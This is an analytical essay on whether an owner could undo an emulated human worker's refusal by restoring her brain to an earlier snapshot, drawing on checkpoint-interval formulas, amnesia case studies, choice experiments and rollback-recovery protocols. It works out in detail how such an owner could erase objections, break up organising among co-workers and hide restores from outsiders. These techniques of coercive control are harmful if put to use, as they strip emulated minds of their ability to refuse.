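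Qin, Tucek and colleagues (2005) ran a real version of this experiment on programs. Their system, *Rx*, responds to a crash by returning the program to a recent snapshot and running it again in a changed environment, for example with extra space around each block of memory. They compare this to removing milk from the diet of someone who is allergic to it. They tested *Rx* on four server programs containing six bugs, two of which they had planted. Five of the bugs were deterministic, so restoring the program without changing anything led to the same crash. The sixth depended on the chance timing of events, and a plain restore avoided the crash 40% of the time. The programs survived all six bugs when *Rx* also changed the environment.

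All the bugs remained in the program. Once the program has passed the trouble spot, the system removes the changes to save time and memory, but it keeps a table of which change worked so that it can recover faster if the bug recurs. As a last resort, it can drop the user's request that caused the crash. For Ruth, that would mean not asking her to work the long hours, which would end the dispute. Qin and colleagues also mention faults that build up over hours or days, such as a program using up its memory. Restoring a recent snapshot doesn't fix these, because the snapshot already contains the build-up.

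In an earlier paper on where to place snapshots, *On the Optimum Checkpoint Selection Problem*, Toueg and Babaoğlu point out that restoring a program works only against passing failures. A persistent failure will stop the program however many times someone restores it. Their examples of passing failures include mistakes by the people using the program. A manager's tactless remark on Wednesday might be a passing failure, but the worker's hours are a persistent one.

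### What a refusal costs

Each restore costs the owner whatever Ruth did after the snapshot. The owner can reduce the loss by saving her more often, but saving takes time as well, if the software has to pause her while it copies a petabyte or more. Let *d* be the working time that one snapshot takes up, *T* the time between snapshots, and *r* the number of refusals per shift. The owner spends *d* out of every *T* on saving. Refusals come *r* times a shift, and on average each comes halfway between two snapshots and so wastes *T*/2. Adding the two gives

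*share of time lost* = *d*/*T* + *rT*/2

As *T* gets longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The total is smallest where its derivative, −*d*/*T*² + *r*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*d*/*r*)

At that interval the two terms are equal and the total loss is √(2*dr*). Suppose Ruth refuses once every 50 shifts on average, so that *r* is 0.02, and each snapshot takes a hundredth of a shift, or about five minutes. Then the best interval is one shift, and the owner loses 2% of Ruth's time. If the owner saved her only every fifth shift, the loss would be about 5%. Saving her every hour would bring the loss to about 8%, nearly all of it spent taking snapshots.

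Young (1974) derived the formula in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* for long computing jobs, when operators were using rules of thumb with little justification. In his example, an IBM machine averaged 14.72 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its work, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. He treated failures as random but noted that in practice they come in bunches, because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. An owner who restored Ruth without changing her hours would be making a similar mistake.

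*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) examines when the simple formula breaks down. With five minutes per save, the formula worked well in simulations when failures came a day apart, became inaccurate when they came every six hours, and failed entirely when they came every fifteen minutes. Daly's more accurate formula does not include restart time. So if the owner needed an hour to load Ruth and brief her, every refusal would take up that extra hour, but it would not change how often the owner should save her.

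The model assumes that a refusal comes halfway between snapshots. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), this holds on average for every distribution of failures, as long as the failures are independent of the snapshot schedule, which a person's refusals may not be. If the owner saves Ruth every Sunday night and she runs out of patience every Thursday, each restoration erases most of a week's work.

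On the other hand, the formula probably overstates the loss, because Ruth's finished drafts are still on the client's server after a restore, whereas a computer that loses half a shift's calculation has to do all of it again. Ruth has to repeat the learning and any work that was only in her head. If that comes to a quarter of each erased shift, the second term in the formula shrinks to a quarter of its size, the best interval doubles to two shifts, and the total loss halves to 1%. The right fraction depends on the job, and measured learning curves would be a better guide than guesswork.

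### When the objection is older than the refusal

The loss of 1% or 2% is small, but it depends on Young's assumption that someone notices a failure at about the moment it happens, so the newest snapshot is sound. Ruth's owner notices her refusal immediately, but the newest snapshot may date from after she decided to refuse.

Computers have faults of this kind, in which a stray error corrupts data and nobody finds out until the program uses it. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) calculate how much time such errors waste. The operator has to go back to the last snapshot from before the error, so each error loses *T*/2, plus the delay between the error and its discovery, plus the restart time.

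Suppose Ruth's objection forms 20 shifts before it shows, and she refuses every 50 shifts on average. With a snapshot every shift, the owner loses 20 shifts to the delay and half a shift to the snapshot interval at each refusal, or about 40% of her work. Nearly all of that loss comes from the delay. The result depends on what the 50 shifts refer to. If the objection takes 50 shifts to form and another 20 to show, the owner loses 20 shifts out of every 70, or about 29%. Either way, the loss is many times the 2% given by the simple formula, although it too would be smaller if Ruth's finished drafts survived.

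The loss could also be much larger than 40%, because that figure assumes that a restored Ruth works another 50 shifts before she refuses again. Suppose instead that she refuses at shift 50 because of everything that has built up since the job began. The owner restores her to shift 30, and 20 shifts later she refuses again. However often this repeats, the owner keeps only what she learned in the first 30 shifts. To end the cycle, the owner has to change Ruth's conditions or restore her to an even earlier snapshot.

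Aupy and colleagues prove that, if the operator keeps every snapshot, the delay in detecting an error has essentially no effect on how often to take them, because it adds the same amount to the time lost per error whether the operator saves hourly or weekly. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, find that the delay does matter. In their example, a computer that fails once an hour and takes one second to save should do so about every 1.4 minutes, but if it takes two minutes to detect a failure, the best interval rises to slightly more than two minutes. The reason seems to be that their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so a delay slightly shorter than one interval is counted as zero. That can't be right for Ruth, because the owner loses every shift she worked after the objection formed,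 whether or not those shifts add up to a whole interval, so Aupy and colleagues' accounting fits her better.

In both papers, the operator has to keep more than one snapshot, which could be expensive for a human brain. Suppose the delay before an objection shows follows the exponential distribution that Aupy and colleagues use, with an average of 20 shifts. If the owner saves Ruth every shift and keeps the last 30 snapshots, the chance that all 30 already contain the objection is up to 23% by their formula. Getting that chance below 1% takes 94 snapshots. At the one to three petabytes estimated earlier for a human brain, that is 94 to 282 petabytes for one lawyer, unless the owner stores only the differences between snapshots. An owner who had recorded all of Ruth's inputs and random numbers could keep a single old snapshot and recreate any later state by exact replay, but would have to pay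 for the running time.

The owner must be able to recognise the right snapshot to use it. Aupy and colleagues criticise an earlier model of late detection because it left unclear how to tell when the error had happened. They propose checking the program at intervals, always just before a snapshot, so that some snapshots are known to be good. If checks take longer than snapshots, the operator takes several snapshots for each check. Ruth's owner might save her every night and interview her once a month about how she feels. An interview is much less reliable than a test for corrupted data, since Ruth could keep her opinion to herself, or the interview might prompt her to form one.

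After a refusal, the owner could search the old snapshots to find when the objection began. The owner would start a copy from the middle snapshot, ask her what she thinks of the hours, and move to an earlier or later snapshot depending on the answer. Seven interviews are enough to search 94 snapshots if the copies answer honestly and the objection never went away once it had formed. But a person's objection may come and go for weeks before it settles. There might then be no single shift on which it began, and the owner would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate in a snapshot that would preserve a month's work.

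### Notes for the next Ruth

Handover notes could recover part of what a restore erases, but the restored worker has to spend time reading them. Suppose the owner restores Ruth to the same snapshot after every 40 hours of work, and each version of her leaves notes that take half an hour to read. The second Ruth reads for half an hour and works for 39½. The eleventh has notes from ten predecessors and reads for five hours. After *n* restores, the time left for work is

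40 − *n*/2 hours

and after 80 restores it is zero. The eighty-first Ruth spends her whole 40 hours reading about the contracts and never gets to draft one. The first 80 versions do 1,620 hours of work between them, about half of the 3,200 hours for which the owner ran them. That is also the most the owner will ever get from this arrangement, however long it goes on.

To limit the reading time, each Ruth could rewrite the notes instead of adding to them. If she kept them to five hours' reading, every later version would have 35 hours for work. She could also condense older material more heavily, and if she halved the reading time of the existing notes at each restore before adding a new half-hour, the total would never reach one hour. But she has to decide what to cut without remembering most of it, and she would be likely to drop something like an exception to a client's usual terms that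 came up once, sixty periods ago. Rewriting also takes time, which the owner has to subtract from the hours saved.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a more selective method for important decisions. An institution could start a fully reset mind and tell it only what it needs to know for the question at hand. To guard against a slanted briefing, it could inform several copies in different ways, let some of them advise on how to inform the others, and then have them discuss the answer. Ruth could probably give an opinion on a single clause this way. Managing the client's affairs for a year would be harder, because each contract would add to what she needed to know.

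Longer periods between restores let Ruth get more done before reading her notes takes up a whole period, but they don't allow more restores. If the notes on 40 hours of work take half an hour to read, reading about a period takes one eightieth of the time it took to live through it. At that ratio, the notes fill the whole period after 80 restores, however long the period is. With 80-hour periods and notes that take an hour each to read, Ruth gets twice as much done before she reaches the limit. The scientist who returned to her original state every hour would reach it much sooner. At 45 seconds of reading for each earlier hour, her library would take up her entire hour after 80 hours, which is less than three and a half days.

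## What memory loss and repeated choices in people show

Some people face the same situation repeatedly without remembering the last time, and their behaviour gives some idea of what a restored worker might do. Patients with transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of memory that passes within a day, are among the clearest examples.

### Ninety seconds at a time

Radiolab's *Loops* (2011) plays a hospital recording in which Mary Sue Campbell, of Novato, California, repeats the same conversation with her daughter Christine. On 24 August 2010 Campbell had phoned Christine to say that something about the house wasn't right. She didn't recognise the black truck on the driveway, which belonged to her boyfriend and had been there for ten years. In the recording, Campbell asks the date, hears that it is August 24, realises that her birthday has passed, and says "darn". Christine explains about the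 paramedics, Campbell says how creepy it is, and then she asks the date again. Each round took about ninety seconds. When Christine told her that they had been having the same conversation for two and a half hours, Campbell was amazed and asked what day of the week it was.

Anyone who can't remember the date will ask for it again. The "darn" is more interesting because it means that the same news disappointed Campbell each time, and Campbell said so in the same tone of voice. If Ruth's objection is a similar reaction to learning about her hours, she would probably object again whenever she learned about them.

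The Independent's *The frightening effects of transient global amnesia* describes an attack that Frank McAndrew, a psychology professor, had. His wife recalled that he repeated his questions with the same words, inflection and hand gestures. *Repetitive Questioning and Writing in a Patient with Transient Global Amnesia*, by Koo, Kim and Nam, describes a 52-year-old woman who also repeated herself in writing. During an attack of about six hours, she wrote repeatedly about the date, her worries over her younger sister's marital situation, and her children's school and grades. Writing a worry down did not stop her from writing it again, which suggests that handover notes may not work well, although Ruth, unlike this patient, would remember reading hers.

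Striking patients are more likely to appear in case reports, however. Jonathan Vlahos, the emergency doctor who treated Campbell, told Radiolab that everyone with the condition becomes a broken record, but he had seen only about six such patients. *ED Evaluation of Transient Global Amnesia* reports that 60% to 90% of patients ask repetitive questions. Williamson and Larner (2015), in *Transient global amnesia*, write that patients tend to repeat questions and statements "often in the same order", which allows for some variation. Koo's patient was agitated and cried early in her attack, so her mood may have changed while her questions stayed the same.

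The setting also encourages repetition. Campbell stayed in the same hospital with the same daughter, whose answers hardly varied, and each answer prompted Campbell's next remark. Ruth's colleagues, however, would remember her first week and probably talk to her differently in the second.

Forgetting can also make people repeat something they would otherwise have done only once. Patients with lasting amnesia who cannot recall a recent meal will eat several in quick succession, according to *Interactions between metabolic, reward and cognitive processes in appetite control*. They do this even though their stomachs are full, because remembering a meal is part of what normally stops people from eating another. Complaining may work in a similar way. An emulated worker who has complained about her hours might be content to leave the subject alone for a month, but restoring her to an earlier snapshot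 would remove that satisfaction.

### Forgetting a visit to the dentist

Midazolam, a common sedative, often prevents people from forming memories while they can still talk. *Lack of recall after sedation for cataract surgery* notes that patients who take it before meeting their anaesthetist may answer every question and later remember almost nothing of the meeting. This is quite like talking to an emulation and then restoring her. Asking such patients to make the same decision twice would be a useful test of whether people who have forgotten a refusal refuse again. The dental studies measured how well patients cooperate on successive visits, which is less direct evidence.

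In *Efficacy of Oral Midazolam for Sedation and Amnesia in Preschool Children*, about 90% of the children had amnesia twelve hours after treatment, but 8 of the 38 children on the lower dose had been too resistant for the dentist to finish as planned. In *Hypnosis and Sedation for Anxious Children Undergoing Dental Treatment*, children treated with midazolam and hypnotic techniques cooperated less at each consecutive session. By contrast, *Conscious Sedation Procedures Using Intravenous Midazolam for Dental Care* reported that sedation of patients with dental anxiety was at least partly successful in 92% of first sessions and 99% of later ones.

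These results are hard to apply to Ruth. A sedated child still remembers the waiting room, and may have learned to dislike the dentist without recalling the drill. Patients who found the first session unbearable may not have come back, which would make the later sessions look better. The treatment may also have changed between visits.

*Midazolam for sedation before procedures in adults and children* includes a trial that asked 260 patients whether they would go through the procedure again with the same sedation. Those given midazolam were about a tenth as likely to be unwilling as the other patients, although the reviewers rate the evidence as low quality. They may have been more willing because they forgot the procedure, because it distressed them less at the time, or both. An owner who restored Ruth would gain whatever willingness comes from forgetting, without having made the work any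 easier for her.

### What people keep without remembering it

Early in the twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient while shaking her hand. She was later reluctant to shake hands with him, although she had no specific memory of the pinprick, according to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*. Her resistance survived the loss of memory because her brain had kept some trace of the pin. If Claparède could have restored her to a snapshot from before the first handshake, that trace would have been gone too, and she would presumably have offered her hand again.

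Skills can survive in the same way. Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., could not form new memories of events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Over several days he still got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient* describes this as a general pattern in people with profound amnesia, who can still use skills and learn whether an experience was pleasant or unpleasant. A lawyer with Molaison's condition might therefore get faster at a client's contracts without knowing why, whereas restoring Ruth would return her to the speed she had on Monday.

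Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, tested whether feelings outlast the memory of what caused them. They showed sad film clips to patients with damage to the hippocampus, and happy clips in a second experiment. Medical Xpress (2010), in *Study: Patients with amnesia still feel emotions*, reports that five patients each watched 20 minutes of clips and took a memory test about ten minutes later. A healthy person recalls around 30 details from each clip, but one patient recalled none. The patients still felt sad, and in two of them the sadness did not fade as it does in healthy people. Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014), in *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, found much the same in 17 patients with probable Alzheimer's disease. Their sadness lasted more than half an hour, even when they had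 no conscious memory of the films.

Justin Feinstein concluded that routine neglect in nursing homes may leave patients sad and lonely even when they can't remember why. If an owner neglected Ruth and then restored her, no such feeling would remain, because a restore returns the whole brain to its earlier state, including the parts that hold moods, habits and learned aversions. A restore therefore erases more than any amnesia does. An amnesic patient who turns against someone a second time may be responding to a surviving trace, so the case is weak evidence about how a restored worker would behave. It is better evidence about a worker whose owner deletes only selected memories. Ruth might then forget the hours and still feel a dislike of the manager that she could not explain.

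### Personality without the memories behind it

A snapshot includes Ruth's character as it was on Monday, but her disposition to refuse might be weaker without the three days of events that led her to act on it. Cases of patients who have lost memories of far more than three days suggest that people's character, or at least their knowledge of their own character, depends surprisingly little on remembering particular events.

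D.B., a 79-year-old man, suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen after a cardiac arrest and could no longer recollect anything he had ever done. Researchers asked him twice which personality traits described him, and asked the daughter he lived with to rate him. *Sameness and the self* reports that his answers were reliable and fitted how other people saw him, and that he knew his own traits as well as healthy people his age did.

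After a head injury, a student called W.J. lost her memories of the previous six months but kept some older ones, so her case looks more like restoring a snapshot. She rated her personality five days after the injury and again later. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* cites her among patients whose memory loss had no real effect on how they judged themselves.

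The patient K.C. is a more awkward case. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus and damaged much else, and he could no longer relive any event from his life. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him after the accident as polite, friendly and rather reserved, whereas he and others remember him as a thrill-seeking extrovert before it. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* argues that he could update his knowledge of his own traits because his general knowledge was almost intact. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose general knowledge was also impaired, could not update hers as dementia changed her personality.

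K.C. therefore shows that a man can know what he is like without remembering anything he has done. His personality changed after his accident, but a restore would not injure Ruth's brain, so there is no reason to expect the same change in her. These studies mostly rely on questionnaires, however, so even if D.B. was stubborn and knew it, that would not establish whether he would still refuse an unreasonable request.

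### How closely would a second run match the first?

Unless the owner arranged an exact replay, Ruth's second week would differ a little from her first. Experiments on repeated choices give some idea of how much small differences matter. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people 10 pairs of monetary gambles 20 times, with other questions in between, and many of them gave different answers to the same question. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences* lists later studies with the same result, including one by Hey and Orme in 1994. People are least consistent when they barely prefer one option to the other.

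*When Flexibility Is Stable* is more useful here because it separates the choices people remembered from those they had forgotten. Participants chose between smells, then chose again a week later. They made the same choice 82% of the time when they remembered the first one and 79% of the time when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. But after difficult choices, their ratings of how pleasant the smells were changed even when they had forgotten which one they chose, so choosing had apparently altered their preferences slightly. A restore would undo that change as well as erase the memory, so restored people might match their first choice less than 79% of the time.

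The average also hides how people differ. Perhaps everyone repeats a choice with probability 0.79. Or perhaps 58% of people always choose the same smell and the other 42% in effect toss a coin, which gives the same average:

0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79

These two possibilities give the same match rate after one repetition but different rates after five. If everyone repeats with probability 0.79, the chance that a person matches her original choice all five times is 0.79⁵, or about 31%. If the group is a mixture, it is 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5⁵, or about 59%. An owner who had seen Ruth refuse only once would not know which kind of person she was. If her choice on Thursday had been close to a coin toss, a few restores would probably produce a Ruth who stayed at work, but if she was one of the consistent people, she would refuse every time.

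What might tip a coin-tosser one way or the other? Possibly something as small as a single spike in one neuron. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured how one extra spike spreads through the cortex of rats. London and colleagues injected tiny currents into 40 neurons in anaesthetised animals and counted how often a neuron fired when it otherwise would not have. They estimated that a spike arriving from one neighbouring cell has about a 1.9% chance of causing an extra spike. Since each neuron connects to about 1,500 others, one extra spike causes about

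0.019 × 1,500 ≈ 28

more. If each of those caused another 28, there would be about 17 million after five steps. In practice the growth soon stops, because some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons, which prevent other cells from firing. Eventually the network gains and loses spikes at the same rate, but by then the pattern of activity is different.

Simulated brains behave similarly. *Synchronous chaos and broad band gamma rhythm in a minimal multi-layer model* (2011) compared runs of a visual cortex model with and without one particular spike, and the two runs had diverged by the end of the network's second cycle. So Ruth's neurons would probably stop matching their first run almost at once.

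Her decisions could still match. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably carries information mainly in average firing rates across many neurons, and one spike hardly changes those. In an example from simulated networks in *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011), skipping one spike led to a different pattern of activity, but the network compensated with a single extra spike. *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular* (2018) estimates that one extra spike in a typical cortical network leads to between 20 and 1,000 more, but this larger effect also dies out on average.

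The amount of divergence could depend on how the builders modelled each cell. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024), networks became much less chaotic when the model neurons started their spikes more abruptly. Noise also varies across real cortex. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. The neurons' responses to touch often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

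None of these experiments followed a disturbance from a single spike to a decision. The most likely interpretation is that Ruth would still refuse if she had strong reasons to, but might refuse or comply if she was wavering on Wednesday night.

### Slow grievances and organised refusals

Ruth took three days to reach her decision. Patients in an attack of transient global amnesia can hold new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, according to *Guideline "Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)" of the German Society of Neurology*, so none of them could hold a grievance for three days. Their cases are evidence about quick reactions, such as disappointment at a missed birthday. A decision that depends on several days of experience has more chances to turn out differently when repeated.

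A restored Ruth would also be in a very different state of mind from an amnesic patient. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*, describe people with severe amnesia who repeatedly felt that they had only just woken up. One compared it to waking from a three-minute nap. Clive Wearing, a musician with one of the worst recorded cases of amnesia, kept writing in his diary that he was now awake. Ruth would instead experience Monday as following directly from Sunday, and she would form new memories normally.

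The patients are few, and their injuries may have affected more than memory. The choice experiments used healthy people, but the choices were minor, such as which of two smells they preferred. Nobody in these studies was refusing to work, and someone who refuses on principle has usually thought about how refusing will affect her. Amnesia might not prevent this, since Servais and colleagues mention research in which K.C. could still reason about the long-term consequences of his decisions.

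Nobody in the medical cases was organising, either. Organisers have to remember who has agreed to what, which would be very hard for people with severe amnesia. The lack of organising in these cases should not reassure an owner, because a restored worker could start organising again as soon as she was running, with help from any colleagues who remembered her last attempt.

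## What computing research shows about undoing a worker's past

After an emulated worker is restored to a snapshot, its colleagues may still remember what it has forgotten. Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s in programs that work together by sending each other messages. When one program crashes and is restarted from a snapshot, the others may still hold messages that it has no record of sending. A programmer undoing an error therefore has to work out which other programs must also go back, and how far. The owner of an emulated worker faces the same question about its colleagues when undoing a refusal.

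### Three workers and a journalist

Suppose Ruth shares her office with two other emulated lawyers, Ben and Clara, and the owner saves all three at nine on Monday morning. By Monday evening Ruth thinks her hours are unfair. On Tuesday she persuades Ben to refuse them with her. On Wednesday Ben persuades Clara, and on Thursday Clara writes to a journalist. The owner finds out that evening.

The owner traces the trouble to Ruth and restores only her. Ruth now has no complaint, but Ben, whom she recruited on Tuesday, remembers her making one. When he asks her on Friday whether they are still going ahead, she hears her own arguments from a friend who found them convincing, and he will probably recruit her.

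*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains why the same mistake causes trouble in software. If the sender of a message returns to a state from before it sent the message, the receiver has to return to a state from before the message arrived. Otherwise the two states together include a message that was received but never sent, which could not happen in a run without failures.

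By that rule, the owner who restores Ruth must also restore Ben. Ben's Monday snapshot predates his conversation with Clara, so she must be restored too. The owner has only Monday's snapshots, so all three workers return to Monday morning. These snapshots form a recovery line, a set of one snapshot per worker in which no worker remembers a message that its sender has not yet sent. The owner loses four shifts of learning from each worker, twelve in all. This includes Clara's learning from Monday and Tuesday, although she had no complaint until Wednesday.

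Nightly snapshots might save some of this work. Ruth has to return to Monday morning, before her objection formed, but Ben could return to Monday night and Clara to Tuesday night. The owner would lose nine shifts instead of twelve. This works only if the three had hardly spoken before those snapshots were taken. If Ruth asked Ben about a clause on Monday afternoon, then on Monday night Ben remembers a question that the restored Ruth has not yet asked, so he has to return to Monday morning as well. If either of them spoke to Clara on Monday, she has to return to Monday morning too. People who share an office talk all day, so all three would probably have to return to Monday morning.

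An owner could decide that a question about a clause doesn't matter and let Ben remember it. Programs can fail when their records disagree, but Ben might just think Ruth was getting forgetful.

The owner also has to be stricter than a programmer. If the owner restores only Clara, Ben remembers persuading her but she doesn't remember it. Programmers accept this state as consistent because it looks the same as one in which a message is still on its way. Some systems even deliver the message again. Vidal (2024), in *An Asynchronous Scheme for Rollback Recovery in Message-Passing Concurrent Programming Languages*, gives the example of a bank program that acknowledges a customer's request to withdraw $50 and then fails a safety check. The bank program returns to its snapshot, the customer's program loses its record of the acknowledgement, and the request goes back onto the network so that the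 customer need not send it twice. In Ruth's office, the same procedure would return Ben's email to Clara's inbox as unread, and it could persuade her again.

### How many people have to go back?

Restoring the whole firm would be the safe choice, but it would waste the work of people who never heard about the resistance. *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming* (Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that undoing an action should affect only what depends on it. In the paper's example, one program sends only zeros and another sends only ones to a third program, which divides by each number it receives, so a zero causes an error. The method gives every message a unique key and tracks which events depend on which, so a programmer can undo the events that led to the zero without undoing the work of the program that sent ones.

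An owner with similar records could spare a fourth lawyer who had no contact with Ruth, Ben or Clara that week, but could not use them to keep Clara's own training. Vidal uses the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's definition of dependence, in which anything a program does may depend on everything it did before. What Clara learned about a client on Thursday counts as depending on Wednesday's talk with Ben, even if the two are unrelated. To remove only the talk, the owner would need to delete selected memories from her brain, which nobody knows how to do.

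The records would also be incomplete. Software can log every message, but people also influence each other through tone of voice, by leaving early, or by going quiet when the manager comes in. If Ruth told four people on Tuesday, and everyone who had heard told four new people each day, 125 people would know by Thursday night. Real gossip would spread more slowly because people's friends overlap. But an owner who could not tell which conversations had mattered would have to restore everyone who might have heard, or risk missing someone who had.

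Delay makes this worse. *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) describes how, in systems that test their components only from time to time, an error can go unnoticed for a long time while the damage spreads through the system "and beyond". An owner who interviewed workers once a month would have the same problem.

### The domino effect

So far the owner has saved all three workers at the same moment. If the owner saves each of them at a different time, restoring one can undo far more than a week. Brian Randell described this danger in 1975 and called it the domino effect. Randell and Xu (2025) write in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that a single error can make a group of interacting programs lose all their ability to recover.

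Two workers and two messages a day are enough to produce it. Suppose the owner saves Ruth at nine every morning and Ben at one every afternoon. Ruth messages Ben at eleven each day, and he messages her at four. On Thursday evening the owner decides to undo Ruth's day.

1. Ruth returns to nine on Thursday, so she has not sent Thursday's eleven o'clock message.
2. Ben's Thursday snapshot contains that message. He returns to one on Wednesday, so he has not sent Wednesday's four o'clock message.
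3. Ruth's Thursday snapshot contains that one. She returns to nine on Wednesday, so she has not sent Wednesday's eleven o'clock message.
4. Ben's Wednesday snapshot contains it, so he returns to one on Tuesday.

The steps repeat until both are back at the first snapshots the owner took. If they have worked together for a year, the owner has a year of daily snapshots but can use only the first ones without breaking the rule. Taking more snapshots on the same timetable would not help, because every snapshot falls after one of them has sent a message and before the other has replied.

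Elnozahy and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this. With coordinated snapshots, one program tells all the others to stop, waits for every message in transit to arrive, and has them all save together. Only programs that have communicated since the last save, directly or through others, need to take part. Each program then needs to keep only its newest snapshot. Ruth's owner would have to keep older ones too, in case her objection predates the newest. INTERSECT's *Rollback*, a design guide for software that connects scientific instruments, also recommends keeping older snapshots for errors that are discovered late. Keeping the 94 snapshots from the earlier example of a slow-forming objection for each of the three lawyers would take between 282 and 846 petabytes in total.

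Another method is to save a worker just before each message. In Vidal's design, a program with an active snapshot includes that fact in its messages, and the receiver saves itself before accepting one. A later restore then undoes only the message and whatever followed it. With people, the owner would have to save Ben before every conversation. At five minutes a snapshot, saving him before sixty conversations a day would take five hours of his shift.

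Randell's own remedy, also from 1975, was the "conversation". Each program in a group saves its state on entering and may exchange messages only within the group until every member passes a test. If one fails, they all return to their saved states. An owner could run the three lawyers this way, with an interview of all three on Friday as the test. The owner would lose at most a week of work, but the lawyers couldn't speak to clients during that week.

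Whichever method the owner chooses, it would be wise to halt all the workers before restoring any of them. If Ben is still running when Ruth comes back, he can talk to her before he is restored. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a related problem in software, where each program in a chain announces its own return to an earlier state. Programs further along receive several announcements of a single failure and go back each time. In the worst case, the number of returns doubles at each link, and the tenth program goes back 256 times.

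Some unread messages can be cancelled with little effort. *Grid Checkpointing* (2026) describes simulation software in which a program that returns to an earlier state sends "antimessages", each cancelling one message it sent earlier. If the receiver has already acted on the original message, it has to return to an earlier state too, and may send antimessages of its own. Deleting Ben's email from Clara's inbox would work the same way, as long as the owner deleted it before Clara read it.

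Recovery can also cause more disruption than the original fault. *When the Cure Is Worse than the Disease* (Porter and Charapko, 2025) describes large computer systems in which the recovery of one part sets off recovery in the next, with the disruption growing at each step. Something similar could happen in an office. The restored lawyers might ask their colleagues what they missed, the colleagues might then fall behind with their own clients, and the manager who was going to deal with the hours might spend the week on briefings.

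### What the owner cannot take back

Elnozahy and colleagues treat the outside world as a special participant that exchanges messages with the system but cannot be rolled back. They point out that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Likewise, the owner can restore Clara to Monday, before she wrote her letter, but the journalist will still have it.

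Restoring her may make things worse. Suppose the journalist calls to check the story and Clara says, truthfully as far as she knows, that she has no complaint and never wrote to anyone. A journalist who knows about snapshots could then infer that she was restored, which is a better story than the one in the letter. Elnozahy and colleagues quote the standard that a system's state after a successful recovery should fit what outsiders saw it do before the failure, and the restored Clara doesn't meet it because she doesn't remember the letter.

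Engineers deal with this before the message leaves. A program must hold its output until the state that produced it is certain to be recoverable, so that it never has to go back past something it has already sent. With coordinated snapshots this causes long delays, because every process has to save before any output goes out. Ruth's owner, by contrast, wants to stay free to go back, and so would have to hold every letter until any objection behind it had had time to show. In the earlier example an objection took 20 shifts to show on average. Holding all mail for 20 shifts would delay replies by four weeks, which few clients would accept from a lawyer, and about 37% of objections would still take longer than that to show.

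Reading the mail would be cheaper. A clerk could easily stop a letter to a newspaper, but might miss an odd sentence in a contract that the client's lawyers would understand.

The client is part of the outside world too. If Ruth conceded a clause on Wednesday, the client will still remember it after the restore and expect her to keep her word. The firm may then owe things that none of its lawyers remember agreeing to.

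Incoming messages raise a different difficulty because the sender may not be able to produce them again. Elnozahy and colleagues report that recovery systems commonly save each incoming message before the program processes it and feed it in again after a restart. The owner could do this with the client's emails and leave out anything about the hours. In the time it took to read them, Ruth would get back some of what she had lost, much as she would from handover notes. An exact replay, with every input and the same random numbers, would bring back the refusal.

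### How a restored worker could find out

A restore leaves no trace inside the worker. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent problem in ordinary software. If someone crashes a program and restarts it on old data, the program cannot distinguish this from an innocent crash. Ruth's memories on her second Monday are complete and consistent, so any evidence of the restore has to come from outside her.

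The restored worker would find plenty of evidence of the time she has lost. The simplest clue is the date on an email. She might find a finished contract on the server, drafted in her style, with a phrase she thought of only that morning. The client might thank her for a concession she doesn't remember making. Ben might stop talking when she comes in, or ask how she changed her mind so quickly. A newspaper might print the story with her name in it.

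Workers could also try to detect restores. Elnozahy and colleagues describe recovery schemes in which each program counts the stages it has passed through and attaches the count to its messages, so that other programs can tell which of their own states depend on it. Ruth and Ben could similarly number their conversations. If Ben thinks this is their fourteenth and Ruth remembers only eleven, either somebody has restored her or one of them has miscounted. This method fails if the owner restores both of them to the same point, unless they also include someone the owner cannot restore, such as a human client.

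Ruth may know that days are missing without knowing why. Suppose a refusal causes a restore once every 50 shifts and a hardware fault causes one every 500. If Ruth knew these rates and found a gap, she would conclude that there was about a 91% chance she had refused something. To lower that to an even chance, the owner would have to add nine needless restores every 500 shifts, which would raise the total from eleven to twenty and lose good work each time.

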